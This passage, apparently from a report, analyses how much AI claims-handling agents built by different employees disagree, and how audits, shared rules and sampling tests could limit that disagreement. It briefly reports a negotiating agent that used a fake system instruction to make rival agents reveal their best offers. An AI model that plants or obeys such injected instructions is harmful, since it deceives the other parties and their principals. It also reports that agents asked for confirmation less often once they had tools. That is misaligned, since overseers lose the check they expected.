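| Aggressive buyer: price paid | +$0.56 | −$3.35 to +$4.45 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, as seller: price | +$2.68 | +$0.25 to +$5.10 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, as buyer: price paid | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

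Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the evidence for this is weak. The interval for how much aggressive instructions saved buyers includes $2.45, which is the estimated benefit of the better model. Anthropic could compare the models more precisely because the same items often sold in several markets under different models. Each employee's instructions stayed the same throughout, so Anthropic could estimate the effect of aggression only by comparing different employees.

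Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with Imas and colleagues' results. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic tested one feature of the instructions, while the embeddings in the car experiment could reflect any difference in the text. Claude's interviews may also have helped employees who would have written poor prompts, so differences in fluency may have mattered less.

The studies also seem to disagree about the effect of better models. Imas and colleagues found that they made little difference, but a better model gives a bargainer no advantage if the other side has it too. Most of an insurer's agents would get a new base model at the same time, so an upgrade wouldn't necessarily make their decisions more alike.

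Employees in the office market barely noticed when their agents did worse. They rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. A builder's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an agent is doing well.

### Prompt writers who were trying to win

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The paper reports about 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu give a later count of 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt authors.

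Another AI model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often but gained less from the deals they made. Dominant agents gained more when they reached a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to use ruthless tactics. Other agents often ended negotiations with it without a deal, so it struggled to gain much. "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport and then using what it had learned to get a better price.

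These results don't prove that a warm tone caused the agreements, because participants chose the tone of their own prompts. Those who wrote warm prompts may also have known more about negotiation.

The entrants were competing for prizes, which encouraged them to find tactics that others had missed. One successful agent sent its opponents a fake system instruction that made them reveal their best offers. Claims handlers have no similar reason to outdo one another, so their agents would probably differ less than the entrants' did.

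### Do numbers matter more than tone?

The office market suggests that managers could fix the numbers in the instructions and let builders choose the tone. Most of what aggressive sellers gained seemed to come from their asking prices. The sales of one ruby show why the opening price might matter. In one market, an Opus agent asked $60 for it, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. In another, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

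But the sellers chose their own asking prices, and those with better things to sell would ask for more, so Anthropic's analysis can't show that writing a higher number into the instructions raises the final price.

Liang and Xu provide more direct evidence that numbers matter. In 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts, they varied a number in the prompts that set how much value a deal would lose with each round of delay. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the two sides divided the gains. However, that figure depends on how far Liang and Xu chose to vary the numbers, and they didn't compare the numbers' effect with that of tone. Words also affected the split. When two GPT-5-mini agents could exchange only numerical offers, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

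The car experiment can't settle the question either. According to Bronevetsky's notes, the researchers' examples of bad prompts set strict price limits, while their examples of good prompts described a strategy. This probably discouraged participants from using fixed numbers. The embeddings also combine numbers, rules and tone in one measure, so the 63% could come from any of them.

An insurer could compare the effects of a dollar limit and tone by making four versions of each agent and having them all decide the same claims. Each version would accept photographs instead of receipts for items worth up to either $200 or $500, and its instructions would have either a generous or a suspicious tone. The limit would probably matter most for a $300 item without a receipt. Tone might matter more for a slow leak, because no number in the instructions settles that claim.

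### Bargaining for oneself and applying a policy

The main limit of all this evidence is that it comes from bargaining, where people can legitimately want different things. One Anthropic employee wanted to seem nice to coworkers, another wanted to start with very low offers, and a third asked for an agent that talked like an unlucky cowboy. The resulting differences between their agents were wanted, unlike differences between agents that apply the same insurance policy.

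Imas and colleagues came closer to an organisation's situation by paying everyone for the same result, but they gave participants only a goal. In the car experiment, any price between $18,000 and $22,000 was acceptable, and a better price for one side was worse for the other. A policy provides more than a goal. An insurer's manual, for example, specifies what the company owes, at least for clear claims, which could make the agents' answers much more alike than the car prices.

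### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave the same cases to agents that many employees had built independently to apply one policy. An insurer could do this with 40 claims handlers, chosen at random so that AI enthusiasts don't dominate. The handlers would get the same manual, base model and tools, and build their agents without seeing one another's work or the test claims. Each agent would decide the same 60 claims twice, starting fresh each time. The resulting 4,800 decisions would let the insurer estimate level, pattern and occasion noise.

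After submitting their agents, the handlers should decide the 60 claims themselves, without seeing the agents' answers. Comparing the handlers' disagreement with the agents' would show whether building agents increased or reduced disagreement. Comparing each agent with its own builder would give a rough measure of machine fluency, although some of the gap would come from people's own inconsistency. If Ana and Ben would both pay $4,000 for a leak but their agents pay $4,600 and $2,900, the company should look first at how they wrote their instructions. If Ana and Ben would themselves pay $4,600 and $2,900, they disagree about the policy, and better instructions won't resolve that.

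## What has reduced disagreement in courts, clinics and AI systems

Comparing claims handlers with their own agents can show an insurer where the disagreement comes from, but not how to reduce it. Courts, hospitals and AI researchers have tried several remedies, but none of the tests used agents that employees had built for themselves. Researchers have tried the last three remedies in the table on AI systems, while the case for using the first two on custom agents rests on analogy.

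| Remedy | How it could reduce disagreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion before one person decides | Decision-makers learn what colleagues would do | Federal judges |
| Second opinions | A majority overrules an unusual answer | Pathologists, in a simulation |
| Averaging | High and low errors partly cancel | Arithmetic |
| Judging parts of a case separately | Everyone considers the same parts | Job interviews, AI underwriting |
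| A clearer shared rubric | An instruction has fewer possible readings | AI judges |
| A decision rule outside the prompt | The same facts always lead to the same action | Small language models |

### Judges who discussed the case first

By the 1960s, federal judges in Chicago, Detroit and Brooklyn were meeting in sentencing councils. Before sentencing a defendant, a judge heard what sentence colleagues would give in the same case, and then decided alone.

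The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) examined 8,520 cases from these three courts and from Philadelphia, which had no council. For five common crimes, such as car theft and forgery, the researchers tracked how much the sentences of similar defendants varied before and after each council began. They separately analysed prison terms, probation terms and the share of defendants imprisoned, which gave 30 combinations of court, crime and type of sentence.

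| Court | Disparity fell | No change | Disparity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Detroit | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Brooklyn | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 15 | 8 |

The researchers had not expected any increases. They suggest that results differed between courts because the councils worked differently. Chicago's judges cared about reaching consensus and could get advice from all their colleagues. Brooklyn's three-judge councils hurried through many cases while other judges waited in line, and showed little concern when they failed to agree. Brooklyn's judges may have learned exactly how their views differed without feeling any need to reconcile them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after seeing the results, and three courts are too few to test it.

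The evaluation also compared different defendants in different years, so changes in the cases could have hidden a small effect or looked like one. *Sentencing Councils* (1975) measured disparity more directly, by comparing the sentences that several judges on a council recommended for the same defendant. By this measure, the councils in Chicago and Brooklyn removed about 10% of the disparity in the cases they heard. The before-and-after comparison could easily have missed an effect that small, although this doesn't explain why disparity rose in Brooklyn.

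One likely reason the councils achieved so little is that their advice wasn't binding, so a judge could hear it and still impose the original sentence. Agents that see one another's proposed payouts might instead be too easily influenced, since Gao and Xiao's agents mostly copied the top-rated reports they saw. Their payouts would then agree, but the agreement would be weak evidence that the payouts were right.

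### Second opinions in pathology

Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, used the 6,900 breast-biopsy diagnoses they had already collected to simulate systems in which a second opinion could change the result. They formed every possible group of three pathologists who had read the same slide. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the result was the diagnosis shared by two of the three pathologists, or the one of middle severity if all three differed.

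The simulation compared 12 rules for seeking a second opinion. One rule required it for every slide. Three depended on the first diagnosis, two on whether the first pathologist found the slide borderline or difficult, and three on whether the pathologist wanted a second opinion or a laboratory policy required one. The other three combined pathologists who read many breast biopsies with those who read fewer.

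| When a second pathologist reads the slide | Diagnoses that differ from the expert panel's |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.7% |
| Only after a first diagnosis of invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| When the first pathologist wants it or policy requires it | 19.2% |
| Always | 18.1% |
| Always, with only high-volume pathologists | 14.3% |

Part of the advantage in the last row comes from the choice of pathologists, since high-volume pathologists working alone differed from the panel on 21.5% of diagnoses. The second row shows why it matters which cases get a second opinion. Most US laboratories with a policy on second opinions require them for new diagnoses of invasive cancer, where pathologists already agree. An insurer that reviewed only its largest claims could make the same mistake if its agents disagree mainly about small ones.

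Second opinions also made results more consistent. Agreement between two results for the same slide rose from 70.4% with single diagnoses to 79.3% when each result included second opinions, so disagreement fell by about 30%. Kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.71. The first two pathologists disagreed on about 30% of slides, which then needed a third pathologist, so each slide took about 2.3 readings on average. *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, a Chinese study of laboratory tests on breast tumours, reports a similar gain in accuracy, from 80.9% to 90.9% agreement with the reference.

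Atypia remained difficult. Single pathologists differed from the panel on 52.2% of these slides, and the figure stayed above 34% under every rule. The arithmetic of majority voting helps to explain why. If three independent readers answer a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

p²(3 − 2p)

A majority of three readers is right 90% of the time when each reader is right 80% of the time, but only 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore doesn't help with slides that most pathologists misread. The tie-breaking rule may also have inflated the results for atypia. All three pathologists disagreed in 12% of the atypia groups, and the rule then selected the middle diagnosis, which would often have been atypia because it lies between benign tissue and DCIS.

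The simulation assumes that nobody knows the earlier diagnoses. In practice a second pathologist might know the first diagnosis, and only about half the participants said they usually hide their own from the colleague they consult. An insurer can easily hide the first agent's answer from the second agent.

### Averaging and shared errors

*Sentencing Councils* suggested making judges impose the median of the recommended sentences. An insurer could do something similar by paying the average of several agents' valuations. If the agents' deviations from their common average are independent, averaging n of them divides the noise variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged:

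mean squared error = bias² + noise²/n

Suppose a large pool of agents has a bias of −$200 and noise of $632 on a claim, the same as the four agents that valued a $4,000 loss. One agent's mean squared error is 440,000. The average of four randomly chosen agents has a mean squared error of 40,000 + 400,000/4 = 140,000. Averaging more agents reduces the error further, but not below 40,000, the square of the bias.

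The valuations being averaged should come from different agents. In the three-agent worked example, averaging five runs of one agent barely reduced the system noise of $3,740. Averaging one run from each of two agents drawn from a large pool would lower that noise to about $2,650.

Agents on one base model will also tend to make the same errors on the same claims. Let σ be the standard deviation of one agent's errors across claims, and ρ the correlation between two agents' errors. Then:

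variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the agents' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of $1,000, averaging ten agents reduces it to $316. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten agents reduces it only to $742, and averaging a thousand still leaves it above $707. Their averages would look very consistent, because the remaining error is the part the agents share.

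Using several base models should help, but those models can share errors too. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), three Claude models agreed with one another more than three small models from different companies did, though the groups also differed in model size. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared people with five models from different developers. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on factual questions about culture, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective rubrics.

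*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example of a shared error. AI judges scored an investor pitch for a company that would sell school tutoring in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, but neither noticed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. When the judges first had to write down relevant background knowledge, Claude's score fell to 6.5 while Gemini's stayed at 9.9. They disagreed more because Claude had found a serious problem that Gemini still missed.

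### Judging the parts before the whole

In structured judgment, people divide a case into parts and assess each one before forming an overall view. In a structured job interview, for example, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer separately. This makes it harder for one impressive answer to raise the other scores.

Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* lists figures from a 2021 review by Sackett and colleagues of how well selection methods predict job performance. The correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, equivalent to about 18% and 4% of the variance in performance. Results varied considerably around these averages, so a particular structured interview could still predict poorly. The correlations also measure accuracy, not agreement between interviewers, and either less noise or better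 questions would raise them.

*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of three AI systems that decided whether to accept, reject or refer 635 invented applications for small-business insurance. All three used the same 143-page guidebook. The first decided in one step, with fixed guidebook text in its prompt. The second also decided in one step but searched the guidebook for relevant passages. The third sorted the application, identified missing facts and looked for them, then checked any calculations before deciding.

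| Type of application | One step, fixed text | One step, with search | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all the rules | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Requires combining facts | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact available elsewhere | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact unavailable | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

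More than half of the third system's advantage over the first came from applications where nobody could find the missing fact and the right decision was to refer them to a person. The one-step systems often accepted or rejected those applications anyway. Searching the guidebook brought no overall improvement, so attaching an insurer's claims manual to every agent may not be enough.

Richardson and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't vary who wrote the instructions. Their results can still be used to calculate the most that such systems could disagree, because two agents with the same error rate can disagree at most twice as often as each one errs. Two agents with the first system's error rate could disagree on up to 45% of applications, and two with the third's on up to 27%.

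### Shared rubrics and worked examples

Giving agents the same headings may remove some disagreement even if each builder fills in the details. Song and colleagues had three AI judges write their own criteria for each piece of writing before scoring it, and their scores correlated at only about 0.24. Requiring the judges to use the same five headings, such as content and style, while still writing their own criteria under them restored 62% of the total agreement. Correlation doesn't measure level noise, though.

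Han and Kim tested whether clearer wording makes AI judges agree. They split each scoring rubric into separate criteria and found the ones on which five AI judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, then rewrote only those criteria. As a control, the researchers had the same model rewrite an equal number of other criteria, because almost any rewriting might raise agreement, whether or not it fixes the criteria that caused the disagreement.

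On news summaries, the targeted rewriting raised Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, by 0.069 from 0.577. Rewriting other criteria had almost no effect. On medical conversations and general chat, the targeted rewriting did not meet the researchers' standard, an increase of at least 0.05 that chance could not easily explain. The judges' scores did not move detectably closer to people's scores on any of the three kinds of text.

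The choice of worked examples may be part of the reason. The procedure attached examples to 12 of the 23 rewritten criteria, and took them only from items on which all five judges had agreed. If the judges shared a mistake, the examples could have reinforced it. An insurer should take its examples from claims that experienced handlers have settled independently of the agents.

The judges in each condition also received the same instructions apart from the rubric. Custom agents would receive a shared rubric along with their builders' roles, documents and memories, any of which could change how they apply the rubric.

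### A decision rule that builders can't edit

A company could go further and take the decision out of the builders' prompts. Ana's and Ben's agents would read the claim, question the claimant and fill in a form with the cause of the leak, the repair cost, the age of the floor and the evidence for each item. A separate program would then apply the company's rule to the form. Ana and Ben could still choose their agents' tone and attach useful documents, but not change the receipt limit or the deduction for wear.

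*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) describes this kind of separation. A decision function δ uses a context c, which contains the relevant information, to select an action from a set of possible actions A. If δ is deterministic, the same recorded information always leads to the same action, even if a language model estimated some of it.

In one test, a small model had to create a calendar event from a request that might lack the date, start time, duration or attendees' names. In the ordinary version, the prompt let the model decide whether to ask a question or create the event. In the other, the model reported whether the request was complete, and a fixed rule determined the next step.

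| Missing details | Granite: decision in prompt | Granite: separate rule | Llama 3 8B: decision in prompt | Llama 3 8B: separate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 45% | 90% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The separation also made a failure easier to diagnose. When one detail was missing, Llama correctly identified it and the rule correctly called for a question, but Llama then asked about a detail it already had. Restricting questions to the missing details raised success from 75% to 100% without any change to the rule.

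A second test compared writing the policy into the prompt with having a separate program apply it. The model had to find one of 200 invented people from an incomplete description by asking for details, checking a candidate or going back to try another. In the hardest version, it succeeded 35% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 35% with the policy added to the prompt, and 100% when the separate program applied the policy. These were small models and simple tasks, and a stronger model might follow a written policy much better. Sun measured how often the model succeeded, not how often agents with different builders agreed.

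A fixed rule can't remove disagreement about the facts. Suppose the company accepts photographs instead of receipts for items worth up to $500. A claimant without a receipt for a damaged rug would get $490 if Ana's agent valued it at $490, but nothing if Ben's valued it at $510. The $20 disagreement changes the payout by $490. Builders' documents and tools can still affect what an agent writes on the form, so the company also needs common definitions of terms such as "gradual leak" and a common source of prices.

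For yes-or-no decisions, a shared threshold could remove much of the level noise. In the surgery experiment, Bai and colleagues found that the chairs' personas mostly moved the threshold for operating and largely preserved the order of the cases. If agents scored the strength of the evidence and the company set the threshold, a cautious agent could no longer apply a stricter one. It might still score cases too low, so the company would have to compare its scores with other agents' scores for the same cases.

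The rule also has to be binding. Mandatory guidelines brought federal judges' sentences closer together. But according to *Sentencing Reforms and Their Effects*, a National Academies review, lawyers and judges in Denver and Philadelphia said that few judges there made much effort to follow voluntary ones. Builders would probably make just as little effort to follow a template paragraph that they could choose whether to paste into their prompts and could then edit.

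### When the common rule is wrong

A common rule removes the differences between agents' rules, but any error in it affects every claim it covers. In the earlier example of a $4,000 loss, if the company replaced the four agents' separate rules with one that always pays $3,200, noise would fall to zero, but the bias would grow from −$200 to −$800 and the mean squared error would rise from 440,000 to 640,000. A common rule would reduce the mean squared error only if its own error were less than √440,000, or about $663.

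The errors would also all go in the same direction. On 1,000 similar claims, the original agents would underpay by about $200,000 if they shared the work equally, while agents using the common rule would underpay by $800,000. A same-case audit would show perfect agreement among the agents using the common rule. To find the error, the company would have to compare the payouts with reference answers from people who didn't write the rule.

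A mistake in a single rule is at least easier to fix once the company finds it, because one edit corrects every later claim. A mistake that builders have copied into forty sets of instructions needs forty edits. Editing the single rule could also introduce a new mistake everywhere at once, so the company should test the change on reference cases before using it on real claims.

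## Setting a limit on disagreement and testing agents against it

An insurer that has given its agents common rules still has to check whether they now agree closely enough. To do that, it needs a limit on disagreement and a test that the agents could fail. The insurer in this section and its results are invented. Its employees have built 200 agents, including Ana's and Ben's, that settle household claims of up to $10,000. Its software sends each new claim to one of these agents at random.

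### Defining the decision and choosing the cases

The insurer first writes down what counts as an answer. An agent can pay a claim, refuse it or refer it to a person, and if it pays, it also sets an amount. Differences in tone or stated reasons don't count as disagreement.

The insurer then picks 60 closed claims as reference cases, a fixed set kept for testing agents. Forty are ordinary and 20 are borderline. Borderline claims make up 10% of daily work, so the insurer will weight the results to match. Before the test, experienced handlers who built none of the agents agree on the right answer for each case. The insurer picks 40 of the 200 agents at random and has each one decide every case twice, starting fresh each time. That makes 60 × 40 × 2 = 4,800 runs.

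### Why 90% approval still means 18% disagreement

Suppose a share p of the agents would approve a particular claim. If we pick two agents at random, the chance that the first approves and the second refuses is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. So:

chance that two agents disagree = 2p(1 − p)

| Agents that approve the claim | Chance that two agents disagree |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2% |
| 97.4% | 5% |
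| 95% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |

Even when 90% of agents approve a claim, two agents picked at random will disagree about it 18% of the time. Keeping disagreement on a claim to 5% requires more than 97% of the agents to give the same answer.

The share p is the fraction of agents that approve a particular claim. It differs from the fraction of claims an agent approves, because agents that all approve the same 90% of claims never disagree. The insurer must therefore apply the formula to each claim and then average the results. With three possible answers, the chance of disagreement is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. If 80% of agents pay a claim, 10% refuse it and 10% refer it, the chance is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 34%.

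### Working out the limit from the cost of a wrong answer

By the same reasoning as for the skin pathologists, if two agents disagree on a share d of claims, at least d/2 of all answers are wrong. If a wrong answer costs C, disagreement costs at least C × d/2 per claim.

The insurer puts the average cost of a wrong answer at $600. This includes appeals, overpayments and the loss to a claimant whose valid claim it refuses. It could also pay a person $15 to check each claim. The check is worth its price when:

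$600 × d/2 > $15, or d > 5%

The insurer therefore sets its limit at 5%. The calculation assumes that the person catches every error. If the check caught half of them, it would pay for itself only above 10%. The calculation also leaves out errors that all the agents share, because these cause no disagreement.

The limit depends heavily on C. For a kind of claim where a wrong answer costs $6,000, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.5%, which means about 99.7% of the agents would have to agree. An audit of 60 cases can't show that agents are that consistent, so the insurer should probably have a person check all such claims.

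It should set these numbers before the audit, because a manager who has already seen a result of 6% can easily argue that 7% was always acceptable.

### The first result

Two agents disagree on 3% of the ordinary cases and 36% of the borderline ones. In daily work, that would be:

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 36% = 6.3%

This disagreement is above the limit. By the same weighting, an agent disagrees with itself on only 2% of claims, so most of the disagreement comes from differences between agents.

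For amounts, the insurer calculates the average gap between all pairs of agents on each case, counting a refusal as $0. It set limits beforehand of $200 for the median case and an average of $1,000 for the worst tenth of cases. The median gap is $110, so the agents meet the first limit, but they fail the second because the gap in the six worst cases averages $2,400. An average over all 60 cases could look acceptable even if a few claimants' payouts depended almost entirely on which agent they got.

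The six worst cases will look somewhat worse than they are, because the insurer picked them for their large gaps and some of those gaps are partly due to chance. The insurer can correct for this by using 20 of the agents to find the worst cases and the other 20 to measure the gaps in those cases.

### Right decision, wrong amount

Amounts need their own limits because a model can be fairly good at deciding whether to pay and much worse at deciding how much. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 invented motor, property and health claims. An amount counted as correct only if it was within one unit of currency or 0.01% of the reference amount, whichever was larger.

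| Model | Correct decision to pay or refuse | Decision and amount both correct | Average error in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | 64.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1% | 69.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.3% | 73.2% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.5% | 69.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 76.6% | 64.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 74.2% | 47.5% | 28.8% |

Kimi made the most correct decisions but came fifth when the amount had to be right too. The strict tolerance explains some of the drop, since an amount wrong by 1% counted the same as one wrong by 50%. The last column, which covers claims the model would pay, shows that many amounts were off by much more than rounding would explain.

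A language model wrote the claim files, and real files are messier. Four claims experts worked through about a tenth of the material without seeing the reference answers. They matched 96.8% of the decisions and 96.3% of the amounts, so the reference answers seem sound. The study measured accuracy, not disagreement between custom agents, but an insurer that recorded only "pay" or "refuse" would still miss both kinds of problem.

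### How certain the insurer can be

If a later audit finds no disagreement, the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is u, the chance that 300 independent pairs of answers all agree is (1 − u)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when u is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. The rule of three gives nearly the same bound by dividing 3 by the number of observations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule to medical researchers who have seen no cases of a side effect, and warns them not to conclude that the treatment never causes it.

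The insurer could collect 300 independent pairs by drawing a new claim and a new pair of agents each time, as in live sampling. The pairs in its audit are not independent, because they reuse the same 40 agents and 60 cases. Forty agents form 780 pairs per case, or 46,800 in total, and applying the rule of three to that total would give a bound of 0.006%, which is far too low. Suppose four of the 200 agents refuse every claim that rests only on photographs, while the others pay. Two random agents would then disagree on 3.9% of such claims. But a sample of 40 agents has a 41% chance of containing none of the four, in which case all 780 pairs would agree on those claims.

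The small number of cases matters just as much, because 60 cases can't support a limit of 0.5%. If 60 randomly chosen claims produced no disagreement, about 5% of all claims could still be of a kind that divides the agents. Two agents disagree at most half the time on a yes-or-no claim, so the overall disagreement rate could be as high as 2.5%, even before allowing for agents outside the sample.

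A standard formula, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI tests, shows how quickly related observations lose their value. If observations come in groups of m, and those within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average grows by this factor:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With groups of six and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5, and a confidence interval becomes about 22% wider. Intervals widened by a similar amount, 11% to 27%, in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of AI-written research ideas, when the analysis treated each group of six related comparisons as one unit. With the audit's 780 pairs per case and the same correlation, the factor is almost 79, so the 46,800 pairs would carry only about as much information as 590 independent ones.

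### Resampling whole agents and whole cases

The insurer can get a realistic interval by resampling. A program draws 40 agents at random from the 40 in the audit, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It draws ordinary and borderline cases separately in the same way. It then recalculates the disagreement from the drawn agents' answers to the drawn cases, leaving out pairs of copies of the same agent. The program repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

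Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analysed this method for data such as film ratings, where each rating shares a viewer and a film with many others. The variance components from the earlier three-agent example show why it matters. If 40 agents with those components each valued 60 claims twice, the variance of the average payout, in squared thousands of dollars, would be:

98/60 + 7/40 + 5/2,400 + 2/4,800 = 1.81

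The standard error is the square root of the variance, about $1,350. Owen's formulas imply that resampling the 4,800 payouts one by one would give only about $150, because that method treats them as unrelated. Resampling whole agents and whole claims would give about $1,380. No resampling method is exact for data of this kind, but this one is cautious because it slightly overestimates the standard error.

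The interval for the insurer's 6.3% runs from 4% to 9%. The insurer had decided that agents would pass only if the whole interval was below 5%, so they fail. Most of the disagreement comes from a few borderline cases with photographs but no receipts. The insurer sets one receipt limit that builders can't edit, then repeats the audit with new cases of the same kinds. Disagreement is now 2% on ordinary cases and 15% on borderline ones, or 3.3% overall. The new interval runs from 2.0% to 4.8%, so the agents pass.

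If the interval had still included 5%, the insurer would have needed more cases, most of them ordinary claims. Ordinary claims count for 90% of the overall figure, so a small uncertainty about them affects it more than a larger uncertainty about borderline claims.

### An entry test for new agents

Employees will keep building agents after the audit. Their employer can test each new agent on 60 cases with agreed answers and pass it if it departs from those answers at most three times.

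Factories use the same kind of test to decide whether to accept a batch of parts. In NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a plan consists of two numbers, the sample size and the largest acceptable number of defects. If an agent's true departure rate is r, its chance of passing the insurer's test is the sum, for k from 0 to 3, of:

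C(60, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 60. At a rate of 2%, the chances of zero, one, two and three departures are 0.298, 0.364, 0.219 and 0.087, which add up to 0.968.

| True departure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% |
| 2% | 97% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 15% | 1.5% |

The test reliably stops only agents with high departure rates. An agent with a departure rate of 5% will probably pass, although two such agents could disagree on up to 10% of claims. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the customary standard is to reject 5% of good batches and accept 10% of bad ones. If a departure rate of 2% counts as good and 10% as bad, the insurer's test rejects 3% of good agents and accepts 14% of bad ones, so it is slightly too lenient. Adding five cases while still allowing three departures would bring both figures within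 the standard.

The rates in the table apply to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose an agent departs from the agreed answer on 1% of ordinary claims and 11% of borderline ones, or 2% of its daily work overall. On a test with 40 ordinary and 20 borderline cases, it has a 74% chance of passing. The insurer should either test on its everyday mix or set the pass mark for the harder mix.

Retakes weaken the test. An agent with a disagreement rate of 10% that gets three attempts, each with new cases, has a 36% chance of passing at least once. But if the insurer tested all 200 agents and every one had a rate of 2%, about six would fail by chance. A reasonable compromise is to allow one retake on new cases and set a pass mark for the combined results of both tests.

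### Testing agents on the job they actually do

An agent may decide differently in practice than it does when an auditor, to save time, shows it a finished claim and asks whether it would approve it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on whether an AI agent should go ahead with a task, such as deleting a file, or check with the user first. It put the same 48 questions in five formats meant to be equivalent, including a menu of options, a shorter version and an open question. The share of cases in which a model chose to act varied between formats by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

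Every model also stopped to ask the user less often when it had tools and had to carry out the task than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A claims agent could likewise answer in a questionnaire that it would refer a doubtful claim, then pay the claim when it had access to the payment system. This is another reason to run the reference cases through the agents' normal software, with real payments switched off.

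Clear rules may make the format matter less. When three of the models worked from explicit written policies, they made the right choice almost every time.

Asking for a rating instead of a decision might also change whether an audit finds bias, but the evidence is mixed. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models assess requests for financial help that differed in the claimant's name, among other things. When the models rated requests one at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants on a five-point scale. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than white claimants. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using ratings, rankings and yes-or-no decisions. They didn't find it, although their ranking tests in lending and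 triage were too imprecise to rule out an effect as small as Lukk's. An insurer can avoid the question of whether the format matters by testing the format it uses.

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether their audit could detect a difference they had planted in the data. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not distinguish a gap of 0.05 from zero. The insurer can run the same check by adding a few copies of an agent with the receipt limit changed. If the audit doesn't detect the changed copies, a finding of low disagreement is weak evidence that the agents agree.

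### When the model or the agent changes

An audit describes the agents as they were on the day of the test. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models grade the same 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer model versions.

| Change of version | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
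| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Claude Sonnet graded essays more leniently after one update and much more strictly after the next, so past updates are a poor guide to future ones. Essay scores are not insurance payouts, and changes in the provider's software may have contributed to these shifts, but an insurer would still face the combined effect of the model and software changes.

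If a new version pays $300 more on average and all the agents switch together, they will still agree with one another. The change is a bias, which the insurer can detect only by comparing the new payouts with the agreed answers or the old payouts. If half the agents switch first, the update adds $150 of level noise until the rest switch. The insurer should keep every agent on a fixed version where the provider allows it, run the reference cases on the new version, and then move all the agents at once.

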